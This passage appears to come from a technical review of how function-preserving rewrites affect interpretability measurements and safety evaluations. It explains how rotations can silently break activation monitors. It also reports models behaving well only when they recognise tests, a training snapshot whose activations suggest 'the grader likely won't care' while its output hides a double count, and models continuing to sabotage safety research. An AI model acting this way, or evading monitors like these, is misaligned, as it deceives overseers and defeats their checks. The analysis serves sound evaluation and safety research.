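Before the rotation, shuffling only reorders one column, so the real component can't exceed its reference. After the rotation, it does exceed it, provided the passage has at least 40 tokens. Each direction's entries add up to 1, so a rotation can take one direction to the other while leaving the all-ones vector fixed. LayerNorm models allow this rotation too.

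### How often the decisions changed

Karasan tested five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on three sets of questions, about company filings, research papers and groups of documents. For each model and question set, he used 50 questions, each with one passage that contained the evidence and one that did not. He rotated each model's residual stream in five ways, which gave 75 comparisons of 100 passages each. He chose the thresholds on separate questions with the original models and used the same thresholds for the rotated models. The rotated models produced the same tokens as the originals on the test prompts, and the log-probabilities of the answers changed by less than 0.0001.

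In the median comparison, the number of components changed for 79% of passages and the decision changed for 26%. The share of changed decisions ranged from 0% to 44% across comparisons. The number of components typically changed by only 2, from a median of 39.

For the four models with RMSNorm, Karasan also repeated the analysis without a rotation, using a new random seed for the shuffles:

| Median share of passages affected | Rotation | New seed |
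|---|---|---|
| Different number of components | 76% | 6% |
| Different decision | 29% | 0% |

The new seed changed none of the 1,200 decisions. With only one rerun per model and question set, the experiment is weak evidence of how much results vary between seeds, but the gap is far too large for random shuffling to explain.

The share of changed decisions partly depends on the fixed threshold. If a rotation lowered every score equally, some passages would cross the threshold even though their ranking stayed the same. Comparing the score of the passage with the evidence to that of the other passage for the same question needs no threshold. The order of the two scores reversed for a median of 10% of questions, so the ranking was more stable than the decisions but still depended on the coordinates.

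The three-coordinate example does not fully explain these numbers either. Before the parallel analysis, the score divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which makes all columns equally variable in every coordinate system. But this step also depends on the axes, and Karasan does not separate its effect from that of shuffling. He did isolate the effect of shuffling along the axes by running the parallel analysis without the division, using the same seed before and after a rotation. The variances along the real principal components stayed the same up to rounding, but the number of components changed for 1,141 of 1,200 passages. In a smaller test of the full score, the share of passages affected was 87% with 50 shuffles and 86.5% with 200.

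Karasan compared the score with two alternatives computed only from inner products, which rotations preserve. One keeps the directions that account for 90% of the variance, and the other uses all directions but gives less weight to those with little variance. Rotation changed both by less than one ten-millionth. Their median AUROCs for separating the two kinds of passage were 0.70 and 0.71, compared with 0.70 for the original score. The log-probability of the answer, which requires no access to representations, reached 0.69.

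### No better shuffle exists

A more careful way of shuffling cannot solve the problem. Karasan proves that no random procedure that builds its reference only from the table of representations can satisfy all three of these conditions:

- it keeps the exact set of values in every column;
- if the data rotate, its reference rotates with them;
- it can change the covariance matrix.

This is because a rotation can make any direction in the data the first axis. A procedure that keeps the values in every column must then keep the values along that axis. If its references also rotate with the data, the reference for the original data has the same values along that direction as the data. This holds for every direction, and by the Cramér–Wold theorem, the values along all directions determine the whole set of points. The reference therefore contains the same points as the data, possibly in a different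 order, and has the same covariance matrix.

An analyst can avoid the conflict by giving up the exact values in each column. For example, the reference can be random Gaussian data with the same total variance, spread evenly over all directions, which rotates with the data. The reference can also be based on other data. The proof needs every rotation, so it does not apply to LayerNorm models, for which we have only the separate example above.

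The theorem also does not determine how much a component count will vary. Karasan derives a lower bound on that variation from the variances along the principal components, but the bound guarantees a change for only 15.2% of the passages tested. The bound is very conservative, so the other counts may change too.

### Gradient scores can produce any ranking

Engineers often use gradients to decide which parts of a model to prune (remove) to make it smaller. A gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. A common rule treats attention heads with small gradients as unimportant.

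Kim tests this rule with one of the simplest changes of coordinates inside a head. Multiply the query weights by a positive number c and divide the key weights by c. The attention scores do not change, but the gradient of the query weights is divided by c and that of the key weights is multiplied by c. If a head's score is the combined length of the two gradients, this can reverse a ranking:

| | Query gradient | Key gradient | Score |
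|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Head 2 | 5 | 5 | 7.07 |
| Head 1 after rescaling with c = 2 | 1.5 | 8 | 8.14 |

As c varies, head 1 can have any score from 4.90 upwards, and head 2 any score from 7.07 upwards. We can therefore produce either ranking by choosing target scores above both minima, in the desired order, and solving for each head's c. Kim proves that this works for any number of components, provided that each can be rescaled independently and both of its gradients are non-zero. When several heads share keys, the result applies to groups of heads. In one layer of the language model DistilBERT, Kim used the method to reverse the ranking of all 12 heads without changing any prediction in the test.

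Kim also ran 66 audits on models trained for GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and compared the three highest-scoring heads in a layer before and after rescaling. The median overlap was 1/3, meaning two of the three heads had changed. Two random choices of three heads out of 12 would overlap by 1/4 on average, so the gradient ranking in the median audit was hardly more stable than chance.

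The overlap depends on how strongly the audit rescales the weights. In a larger series on one task, it averaged 0.79 with factors between 0.5 and 2, and 0.51 with factors between 0.125 and 10. Even the milder range is wide compared with the imbalance in ordinary models, since factors between 0.84 and 1.08 were enough to give the paired matrices equal lengths in eight public checkpoints. The audits therefore show that the function does not determine the ranking, but not how often rankings are misleading in models that nobody has rescaled, though some compression tools do rescale weights before pruning.

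The most striking case is ELECTRA, a language model trained here to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Kim removed the 15% of heads with the smallest gradients, which was 22 heads. Accuracy after pruning was 50.92% when the ranking came from the original weights and 94.84% when it came from a rescaled copy, although the two versions had made the same predictions before pruning. The two lists of heads to remove differed in only four places, but the list from the original weights included every head in the last layer, while the other left out two of them.

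This was the largest gap in 14 audits, and it came from strong rescaling. Mild rescaling of the value and output weights in RoBERTa, another language model, led to a gap of 17.9 percentage points on one task but less than half a point on two others. The lists of heads changed on all three tasks, so unstable evidence about which heads matter does not always make the pruned model worse.

### Three ways to repair a measurement

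One repair is to use an invariant quantity. Kim multiplies the length of each weight gradient by the length of the weights, so the rescaling cancels. If head 1's query weights have length 2, the product is 3 × 2 = 6 before the rescaling and 1.5 × 4 = 6 afterwards. Multiplying lengths does not work for changes that mix coordinates. For low-rank adapters, where any invertible matrix G and its inverse can be inserted between the two factors without changing their product, Kim derives a score from the gradient with respect to that product. The score applies to the whole adapter and doesn't rank its numbered components, which have no fixed meaning.

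Another repair is to convert every model to canonical coordinates, chosen by a fixed rule, before measuring. For queries and keys, the rule can be to rescale them so that their weight matrices have the same norm. Existing code can then compute the usual score. But the rule is a convention, so anyone who publishes the score has to state it. Some rules also fail in special cases. For example, principal components do not provide unique axes when two directions have the same variance.

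The evaluator can also measure an effect on outputs, for example by removing a head and recording how much the logits change. Removing the same head has the same effect in every equivalent copy of the model. The method takes at least one run of the model per head, whereas a gradient gives scores for all heads at once. In Kim's 66 audits, all three repairs selected the same top three heads before and after rescaling.

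Cha and colleagues' experiments show how much useful information the repaired measurements retain, because the correct class of every stored picture is known. The next table gives the accuracy of several readers on networks that store simple shapes or handwritten digits. The rewrites reorder and rescale the ReLU neurons.

| What the reader receives | Shapes, original | Shapes, rewritten | Digits, original | Digits, rewritten |
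|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the weights | 96.7% | 24.2% | 33.0% | 11.5% |
| The same statistics after normalising each neuron | 97.5% | 97.5% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| All weights, normalised and sorted | 71.7% | 71.7% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| The network's outputs at 81 positions | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 74.0% |

All three repaired readers are invariant, but their accuracy differs widely. A reader can also do poorly even when its input contains all the relevant information. In a further test on digits, readers that received the hidden activations in canonical coordinates, together with the outgoing weights and the bias, reached only 38.7% accuracy, although these inputs determine the network's outputs exactly. When Cha and colleagues computed the outputs from these inputs and trained readers on those instead, accuracy rose to 81.5%. The two kinds of reader had inputs of different sizes, so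 the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but it indicates that the form of the information matters a great deal.

Measuring outputs worked best here because the task was to recognise what the network computes. An evaluator who wants to know how a model reaches its answer needs to intervene on its internal computation.

### Measurements that record how a model was trained

The audit tests only whether the function the model computes determines the measurement, so failing it does not refute a claim about training. For example, the very large coordinates in the residual stream fail the audit but still describe something real about training.

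Evidence for such a claim has to come from varying the training, for example the optimiser or the starting weights, as in the earlier comparison of Adam and SGD. It also matters that nobody has rewritten the checkpoint since training, as some compression tools do.

*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) examines the exponent α of a power law fitted to the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix. Researchers have interpreted α as a sign of good training, and well-trained networks often have values between 2 and 6. The team trained handwritten-digit classifiers from starting weights with different values of α, and the final values rose with the starting ones. Networks whose α stayed within 2–6, 10–12 or 18–20 throughout training all reached similar accuracy. In these networks, α therefore carries some information about the starting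 weights and the training algorithm, but a value between 2 and 6 isn't necessary for good performance.

The same study also reset individual layers of trained networks to their starting weights. This often moved α far outside the usual range while accuracy changed little. Mason-Williams and colleagues call these replacements functionally preserving, but even in the least affected layer, about 3% of predictions changed. Such a copy would fail the output check in Kim's procedure, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from an exact rewrite.

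### What a successful audit leaves open

A measurement can be invariant without being informative. A classifier that labels every picture a 3 passes any invariance test because its output never changes, so an evaluator should report how well a measurement performs as well as how stable it is.

The result also covers only the maps tested. Multiplying a whole layer by one positive number multiplies all the eigenvalues of WᵀW by the same factor, leaving α unchanged. But a ReLU layer allows a separate factor for each neuron. If W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, both eigenvalues are 1. Multiplying the second neuron's incoming weights by 4 changes the eigenvalues to 1 and 16, which changes the shape of their distribution. α would therefore pass a test that uses one factor per layer but could fail one that uses a separate factor for each neuron. Sampling maps at random reduces this risk, but covering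 every map requires a proof.

A measurement can pass this test without measuring what its name suggests. Karasan's two invariant scores do not depend on the rotation, but that does not show that they detect evidence. In all three question sets, the passages with evidence contained the same text as the others plus the evidence, so they were longer unless both reached the 192-token limit. A score that responded only to length would also pass the audit. Ruling this out would require passages of equal length.

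Invariance also doesn't show that the model uses a property. For example, a linear probe can read the gender neuron described earlier in every linear coordinate system, even though that neuron cannot affect the output.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) raises two objections to defining interpretability by symmetry. First, the definition does not make clear how a violation leads to practical failure. The audits by Karasan and Kim partly answer this by following the change from a measurement through to a decision. Second, researchers who look only for structure with symmetries that people find interpretable may miss structure that affects behaviour.

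This risk is smaller when the maps preserve the function exactly, because a quantity that differs between two copies with the same outputs can't determine those outputs by itself, though it may do so together with another quantity. In the three-point example, the second readout weight is 1 in one copy and 1/4 in the other, so an evaluator who tested only that weight would reject it. But its product with the second neuron's activation is the same in both copies and contributes directly to the output. When a measurement fails, an evaluator should check whether it is part of an invariant combination before discarding it.

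## Which safety claims can rest on internal representations

AI developers now cite internal representations when they assess whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report released with the model, describes steering experiments on whether the model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes short, plain-language descriptions of the model's activations that a second network generates. Outside the companies, Tsatsos (2026) tested whether a probe for harmful requests keeps working when a developer replaces the model, in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*.

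A measurement can support a claim about a model's function only if it stays the same when someone rewrites the model without changing its outputs and converts the probes and steering vectors to match. This invariance is not enough to support a safety claim. A rotated copy of a harmful model is just as harmful, and every invariant measurement gives the same result for both. An evaluator also needs evidence that connects the measurement with harm, and the kind of evidence depends on the claim.

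### "A probe separates honest from dishonest answers"

Suppose an evaluator trains a linear probe on honest and dishonest answers and reports a high AUROC. The AUROC stays the same under every invertible linear map of the activations if the probe's weights change by the probe rule. Converting the existing probe is better than training a new one, because training can depend on the axes. Tsatsos, for example, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation and then penalises large weights. A rotation changes the standard deviations, so a new probe trained on rotated activations could give different scores. To convert such a probe, the evaluator first divides each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation and adjusts the offset, so that the probe works on unscaled activations, and then applies the rotation.

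A successor with further training is not a rewritten copy of the original model, so whether a probe transfers to it is an empirical question. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models (models before any chat training) and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. These were the developer's chat model and a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek had made by training the base model on outputs selected with its own model R1.

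The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless and 200 harmful requests that share alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt absent from its training data. The table gives the AUROC of the old probe and of a new one trained on the successor.

| Base model | Old probe on base model | Distilled model, old / new probe | Chat model, old / new probe |
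|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 / 0.881 | 0.872 / 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 / 0.930 | 0.925 / 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 / 0.923 | 0.926 / 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 / 0.958 | 0.938 / 0.948 |

On XSTest, training a new probe instead of reusing the old one would have raised AUROC by only 0.006 to 0.033. On OR-Bench, the old probe's AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The XSTest results come from only 450 prompts and overlapping training sets, so the true loss could be somewhat larger. But the results agree across four model families and two sets of prompts, which makes a large loss unlikely for successors of this kind.

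The probes probably transfer because further training starts from the base model's weights and roughly keeps its coordinates, whereas separately trained models share no starting point. Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose directions for detecting deliberately backdoored models generalised between models with the same base but not between models with different bases.

A high AUROC does not show what the probe detects. Tsatsos also trained classifiers that saw only the text of the prompt. The best reached 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640 and the probes reached 0.669 to 0.840, so for one model the probe's advantage was only 0.029. The probes seem to respond partly to whether a request sounds dangerous.

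Tsatsos studied requests, but a probe for honesty needs the same comparison with a text-only classifier. It also needs labels that separate lies from mistakes. These could come from a test like MASK, which Anthropic ran on Opus 5. MASK elicits the model's belief about a question and then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure from a user or a system prompt. A probe for dishonesty should distinguish such contradictions from honest mistakes and from honest answers under the same pressure.

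### When a fixed threshold fails

AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks inputs, but a monitor usually raises an alarm when the probe's score crosses a fixed threshold. Deployment tools such as QuaRot can break such a monitor by rotating the residual stream before storing the model in fewer bits. The rotation doesn't change the model's outputs, but a monitor that keeps its old weights then reads the wrong direction.

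In the three-point example, let the monitor have weights (1,1) and flag any score above 2. Then rotate the activations by 90°:

| | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations and monitor | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Rotated activations, old monitor | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Rotated activations, rotated monitor (−1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A monitor that reads a model's internal representations can miss harmful inputs it used to flag if those representations are rotated but the monitor's weights stay the same. In a wide model, a random rotation leaves the old weights almost perpendicular to the correct ones, and the monitor may even rank harmful inputs below harmless ones. Developers can check for this by storing the monitor's scores for some reference prompts and recomputing them after every conversion of the model. If the conversion is exact and the monitor has been converted correctly,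 the scores will match apart from rounding.

Fine-tuning can shift all of a monitor's scores while keeping their order. Suppose harmless inputs score 0, 1 and 2, harmful ones score 3, 4 and 5, and the monitor flags any score above 2.5. If every score falls by 3, the AUROC is still 1 but the monitor flags nothing.

Thresholds on cosines have the same weakness. Suppose a monitor flags any activation whose cosine with the harmful direction (1,0) is above 0.8. A harmless activation at (1,2) has a cosine of 0.45, and a harmful one at (2,1) has a cosine of 0.89. If fine-tuning moves both by (2,0), the cosines become 0.83 and 0.97, so the monitor now flags the harmless activation too. A threshold on an activation's length is even less secure, because the overall scale of an RMSNorm model's residual stream is arbitrary.

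A probe can still separate harmful from harmless prompts after a model is changed, even when its old threshold no longer works well. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that a frozen probe for harmful prompts kept an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995 after six chat models were fine-tuned. At its old threshold, however, it classified at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of 72 tests. In Tsatsos's experiments on OR-Bench, moving the probes to the distilled models changed their AUROC by at most 0.042, but the share of harmless but alarming prompts they flagged at the default threshold rose from 29–42% to 38–68%.

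A threshold can also fail on new prompts to the same model. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, but the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench.

Quantisation adds rounding errors, which can shift scores even if the monitor is updated to match every rotation. Tsatsos ran the 32-billion-parameter models in 4-bit form, and the probe transferred between them. But he had also trained the probe on a 4-bit base model, so the result does not show how well a probe trained at full precision works on a 4-bit copy. An engineer would have to measure that for each monitor.

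An engineer can reset the monitor's false alarm rate using only harmless prompts, for example by setting the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed. To measure how many harmful requests the monitor still catches, the engineer needs harmful examples, preferably from a source not used in training.

### "This activation lies close to a known harmful direction"

Saying that an activation represents a concept usually means that its cosine with some vector is high. In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model with the gains absorbed, no allowed reparametrisation changes this cosine, as long as the vector is rotated along with the activation. Cosines between value vectors in an attention head are arbitrary, so there the evaluator should use a probe or a metric that reparametrisation doesn't change.

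An invariant cosine can still be uninformative. Tsatsos compared directions in base models and their successors, each pointing from the average representation of harmless prompts to that of harmful ones. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its successors, the cosine between unscaled directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which prompts he held out and which layer he selected using the rest. He attributes this to a few coordinates with very large values. For example, (1,0,10) and (0,1,10) have a cosine of 0.99, although they are at right angles in the first two coordinates. Dividing the third coordinate by 100 lowers the cosine to 0.01.

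Tsatsos therefore divided each coordinate by its standard deviation and did not interpret the unscaled cosines. This is reasonable for models that share their coordinates, but it makes the result depend on the choice of axes. In a rotated copy, the large values spread over many coordinates, and dividing by the standard deviations no longer removes their influence. Whitening with the full covariance matrix would avoid this problem, but 450 prompts are too few to estimate that matrix in 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions. The adjusted covariance matrix that Sadeghi and Becker used for their probes would work here and give the same cosine after a rotation.

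The evaluator should also report cosines for harmless inputs, including some about alarming subjects. If a question about the history of poisoning lies as close to the direction as a request for help with poisoning, closeness indicates the subject, not the intent. To claim that the model acts on what the direction represents, the evaluator must intervene, for example by removing the direction.

### "Steering along this vector changes behaviour"

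During tests, recent Claude models often write that the situation looks like a test, which evaluators call verbalised evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its results are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Anthropic studied this in Sonnet 4.5 with 100 scenarios in which the model could take a harmful action, such as deleting evidence. Without steering, the model mentioned a test in over 80% of cases and never took the harmful action.

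Anthropic then collected 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten came from sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fictional / hypothetical". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. The researchers steered the model against these vectors at every token.

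All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Several also led to harmful actions, usually in 1–5% of scenarios and at most in 8–9%. Ten random features of the same length caused a smaller drop in mentions of tests and no harmful actions. One harmful action in 100 scenarios could be chance, but eight or nine are hard to explain by chance when the ten random features produced none.

In a rewritten copy, the random controls have to be transformed along with the activations and the steering vector. Anthropic gave all feature vectors the same length, set as a multiple of the average length of the residual stream. Rotations and uniform scaling keep these lengths equal, but stretching some directions more than others does not, so matching the lengths again in the stretched coordinates would be a different experiment. Anthropic did not equalise the lengths of the four vectors from prompt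 pairs, so the random features are a less exact control for those.

The effect also varied with the scenarios and the version of the model. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised the rate of harmful actions from zero to a few percent, but in scenarios about financial crime the rate stayed at zero. Steering had a larger effect on an earlier training snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 than on the final one. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, but that its behaviour also improved during training for other reasons.

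Two other explanations are possible. A vector could combine evaluation awareness with something related to ethics, so that steering against it weakens both. Anthropic considers this unlikely, since the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour, but cannot rule it out. Steering may also have made the model reason less carefully. In one example, the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should.

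It is also unclear whether steering removes the model's awareness of being tested or only its mention of it. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of that model's system card, Anthropic found in a later experiment that steering reduced spoken awareness but had little effect on unspoken awareness. A low rate of harm under steering therefore doesn't show how the model would act if it believed it was in ordinary use. An evaluator could check for remaining awareness by testing whether the steered model can still tell tests from real conversations.

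### "The new version is similar enough to inherit the old assessment"

Every finding about a model's function still holds after an exact rewrite, although the model's monitors need converting. Further training changes the function, so algebra no longer guarantees that the findings hold, and a similarity score can't guarantee it either. Theiss and colleagues found similar geometry in small networks that compute different functions. Tsatsos found that the direction from harmless to harmful prompts rotated by 17° to 35° between base models and their successors with little effect on the probe, and the angle did not predict how the probe's AUROC would change.

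The angle is a poor guide partly because it includes movement that doesn't affect the probe's separation of the classes. For a probe with weights w, the gap between the two classes' average scores is w·Δ, where Δ is the successor's difference of means, so movement of Δ at right angles to w doesn't change the gap. Separation can be measured as this gap divided by the spread of the scores. If the classes were two equally wide round clouds and the rotation were the only problem, the old probe would keep cos θ of the separation that a new probe achieves, where θ is the angle. This predicts 82% to 86% for the distilled models, but the old probes kept 88% to 98%.

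Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to harm by about as much as it rotated the harm direction. Tsatsos tested this with 38 control directions, built from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How".

Developers also rely on comparisons of capabilities and behaviour. Anthropic had assessed an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as having a very low risk of acting against its developers' intentions (alignment risk). It reached the same conclusion for Opus 5 because Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning properties. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, reports that Anthropic also applied its earlier risk assessment to Opus 4.8 unchanged.

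Some of the internal evidence for Opus 5 came from a different version of the model. A natural language autoencoder turned activations into short descriptions, and a Claude-based investigator searched them for content missing from the model's visible text. In one case, the model was auditing expenses and found that two rules applied to the same receipt. In its visible reasoning, it planned to note the overlap, but the descriptions of its activations included "the grader likely won't care". The final output counted the receipt twice without mentioning the overlap.

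These activations came from a training snapshot earlier than the released model. The steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 show that snapshots can differ, so one would have to repeat the readout on the released model. Such a description also needs support from an intervention, because the autoencoder could produce a plausible sentence that does not match what the model computes.

Related models can behave very differently on the property a safety claim is about. The UK AI Security Institute gave several Claude models transcripts in which the model had already begun to compromise safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued in 13.6% of cases, and a pre-release version of Opus 5 in 0.1% (2 of 1,482). Opus 5 is the newer model, but a comparison of general capabilities would not have predicted the gap. The institute cautions that all the models could distinguish its tests from real use when prompted.

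A safety assessment carried over from an earlier model should also specify when it stops being valid. *Gemini 2.5 Pro*'s model card assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level either. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that developers are working to improve some of the capabilities being tested. It recommends stating in advance which observations would invalidate the assessment.

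The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind's argument covered only the language model or its tools, memory and guardrails too. If safety depends on a monitor, the monitor is part of the assessed system, so a conversion that breaks the monitor invalidates the assessment even though the model's outputs stay the same.

New evidence can also weaken an old assessment, and anyone relying on an inherited version then has to revise it. For example, in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports increased uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

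### "We found no feature for a dangerous trait"

Whether a sparse autoencoder finds a feature can depend on the metric, the random seed and the dictionary size, so a feature's absence from one dictionary is not an invariant of the model. Reusing a base model's dictionary on its chat version adds another source of error. Tsatsos reports that Kissane and colleagues found base-model dictionaries worked almost as well as new ones on the chat version of Mistral-7B, but reconstructed the activations of a small Gemma chat model poorly. He also cites Galichin and colleagues, who found that a base model's features remain relevant in chat models but fire in different patterns.

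How much a negative result is worth depends on how often the search would have succeeded. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for this. Let q₁ be the probability that a procedure raises an alarm if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the probability that it does so if the model is not. Then n independent attempts without an alarm multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by

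((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ.

Kaur applies the formula to tests of behaviour, but it also fits a search for features. Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has the trait. If the search detects 90% of models with the trait and raises a false alarm for 10% of those without it, finding nothing lowers the chance to 10%. If it detects only half of the models that have the trait, the chance falls only to 36%. A search that raises an alarm equally often in both groups provides no evidence.

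Researchers can estimate q₁ by training models to have the trait and running the same search on them. *Tim Hua's Shortform* mentions work on models trained to act differently in evaluations, which could be used for this. The estimate may be too optimistic if a deliberately trained trait is easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Repeating the search also helps less than the exponent n would imply, because searches using dictionaries trained on the same activations are not independent.

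The activation readouts for Opus 5 are better evidence for the reported findings than for the absence of other problems. The investigator examined transcripts that behavioural monitors had already flagged, so it could have missed a problem visible only in the activations of a transcript they hadn't flagged. Claude models carried out the search and grouped the findings before people reviewed them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar concern, that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions.

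Behavioural tests can supply some of the missing evidence, mainly about common harms. Suppose a dangerous model would respond harmfully to 1% of test prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%. By Kaur's formula, 520 prompts without a harmful response lower the probability that a model is dangerous from 50% to 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to 44%.

### Requirements for each claim

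| Claim | Required invariance | Test | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe separates honest from dishonest answers | Same scores after every function-preserving rewrite, with the probe converted | Reference prompts; new datasets; comparison with a text-only classifier | Whether the probe detects dishonesty or something that usually accompanies it |
| A monitor's threshold still works | Same scores, not just the same ranking | Recompute scores after each conversion; measure false alarms and missed cases after fine-tuning or quantisation | New kinds of input |
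| An activation lies close to a harmful direction | Same cosine under every map that the layer allows, with the direction converted; otherwise an invariant metric | Repeat in a rewritten copy; compare with harmless inputs on alarming subjects; intervene along the direction | Whether closeness reflects the subject or the intent |
| Steering along a vector changes behaviour | Same effect when the vector and its controls are converted | Random vectors of matched strength; several datasets; a check that the targeted property has changed | Whether the vector combines several properties; whether the model uses it without steering |
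| A new version can inherit an old assessment | For an exact rewrite, same outputs and converted monitors; for further training, no algebraic guarantee | Repeat the tests on which the old assessment depends | Behaviour outside those tests; how long the assessment stays valid |
| No feature for a dangerous trait exists | Same negative result across rewrites, seeds, metrics and dictionary sizes | Run the search on models with and without the trait; train a probe on labelled examples; test behaviour | Rare harms; traits unlike those in the test models |
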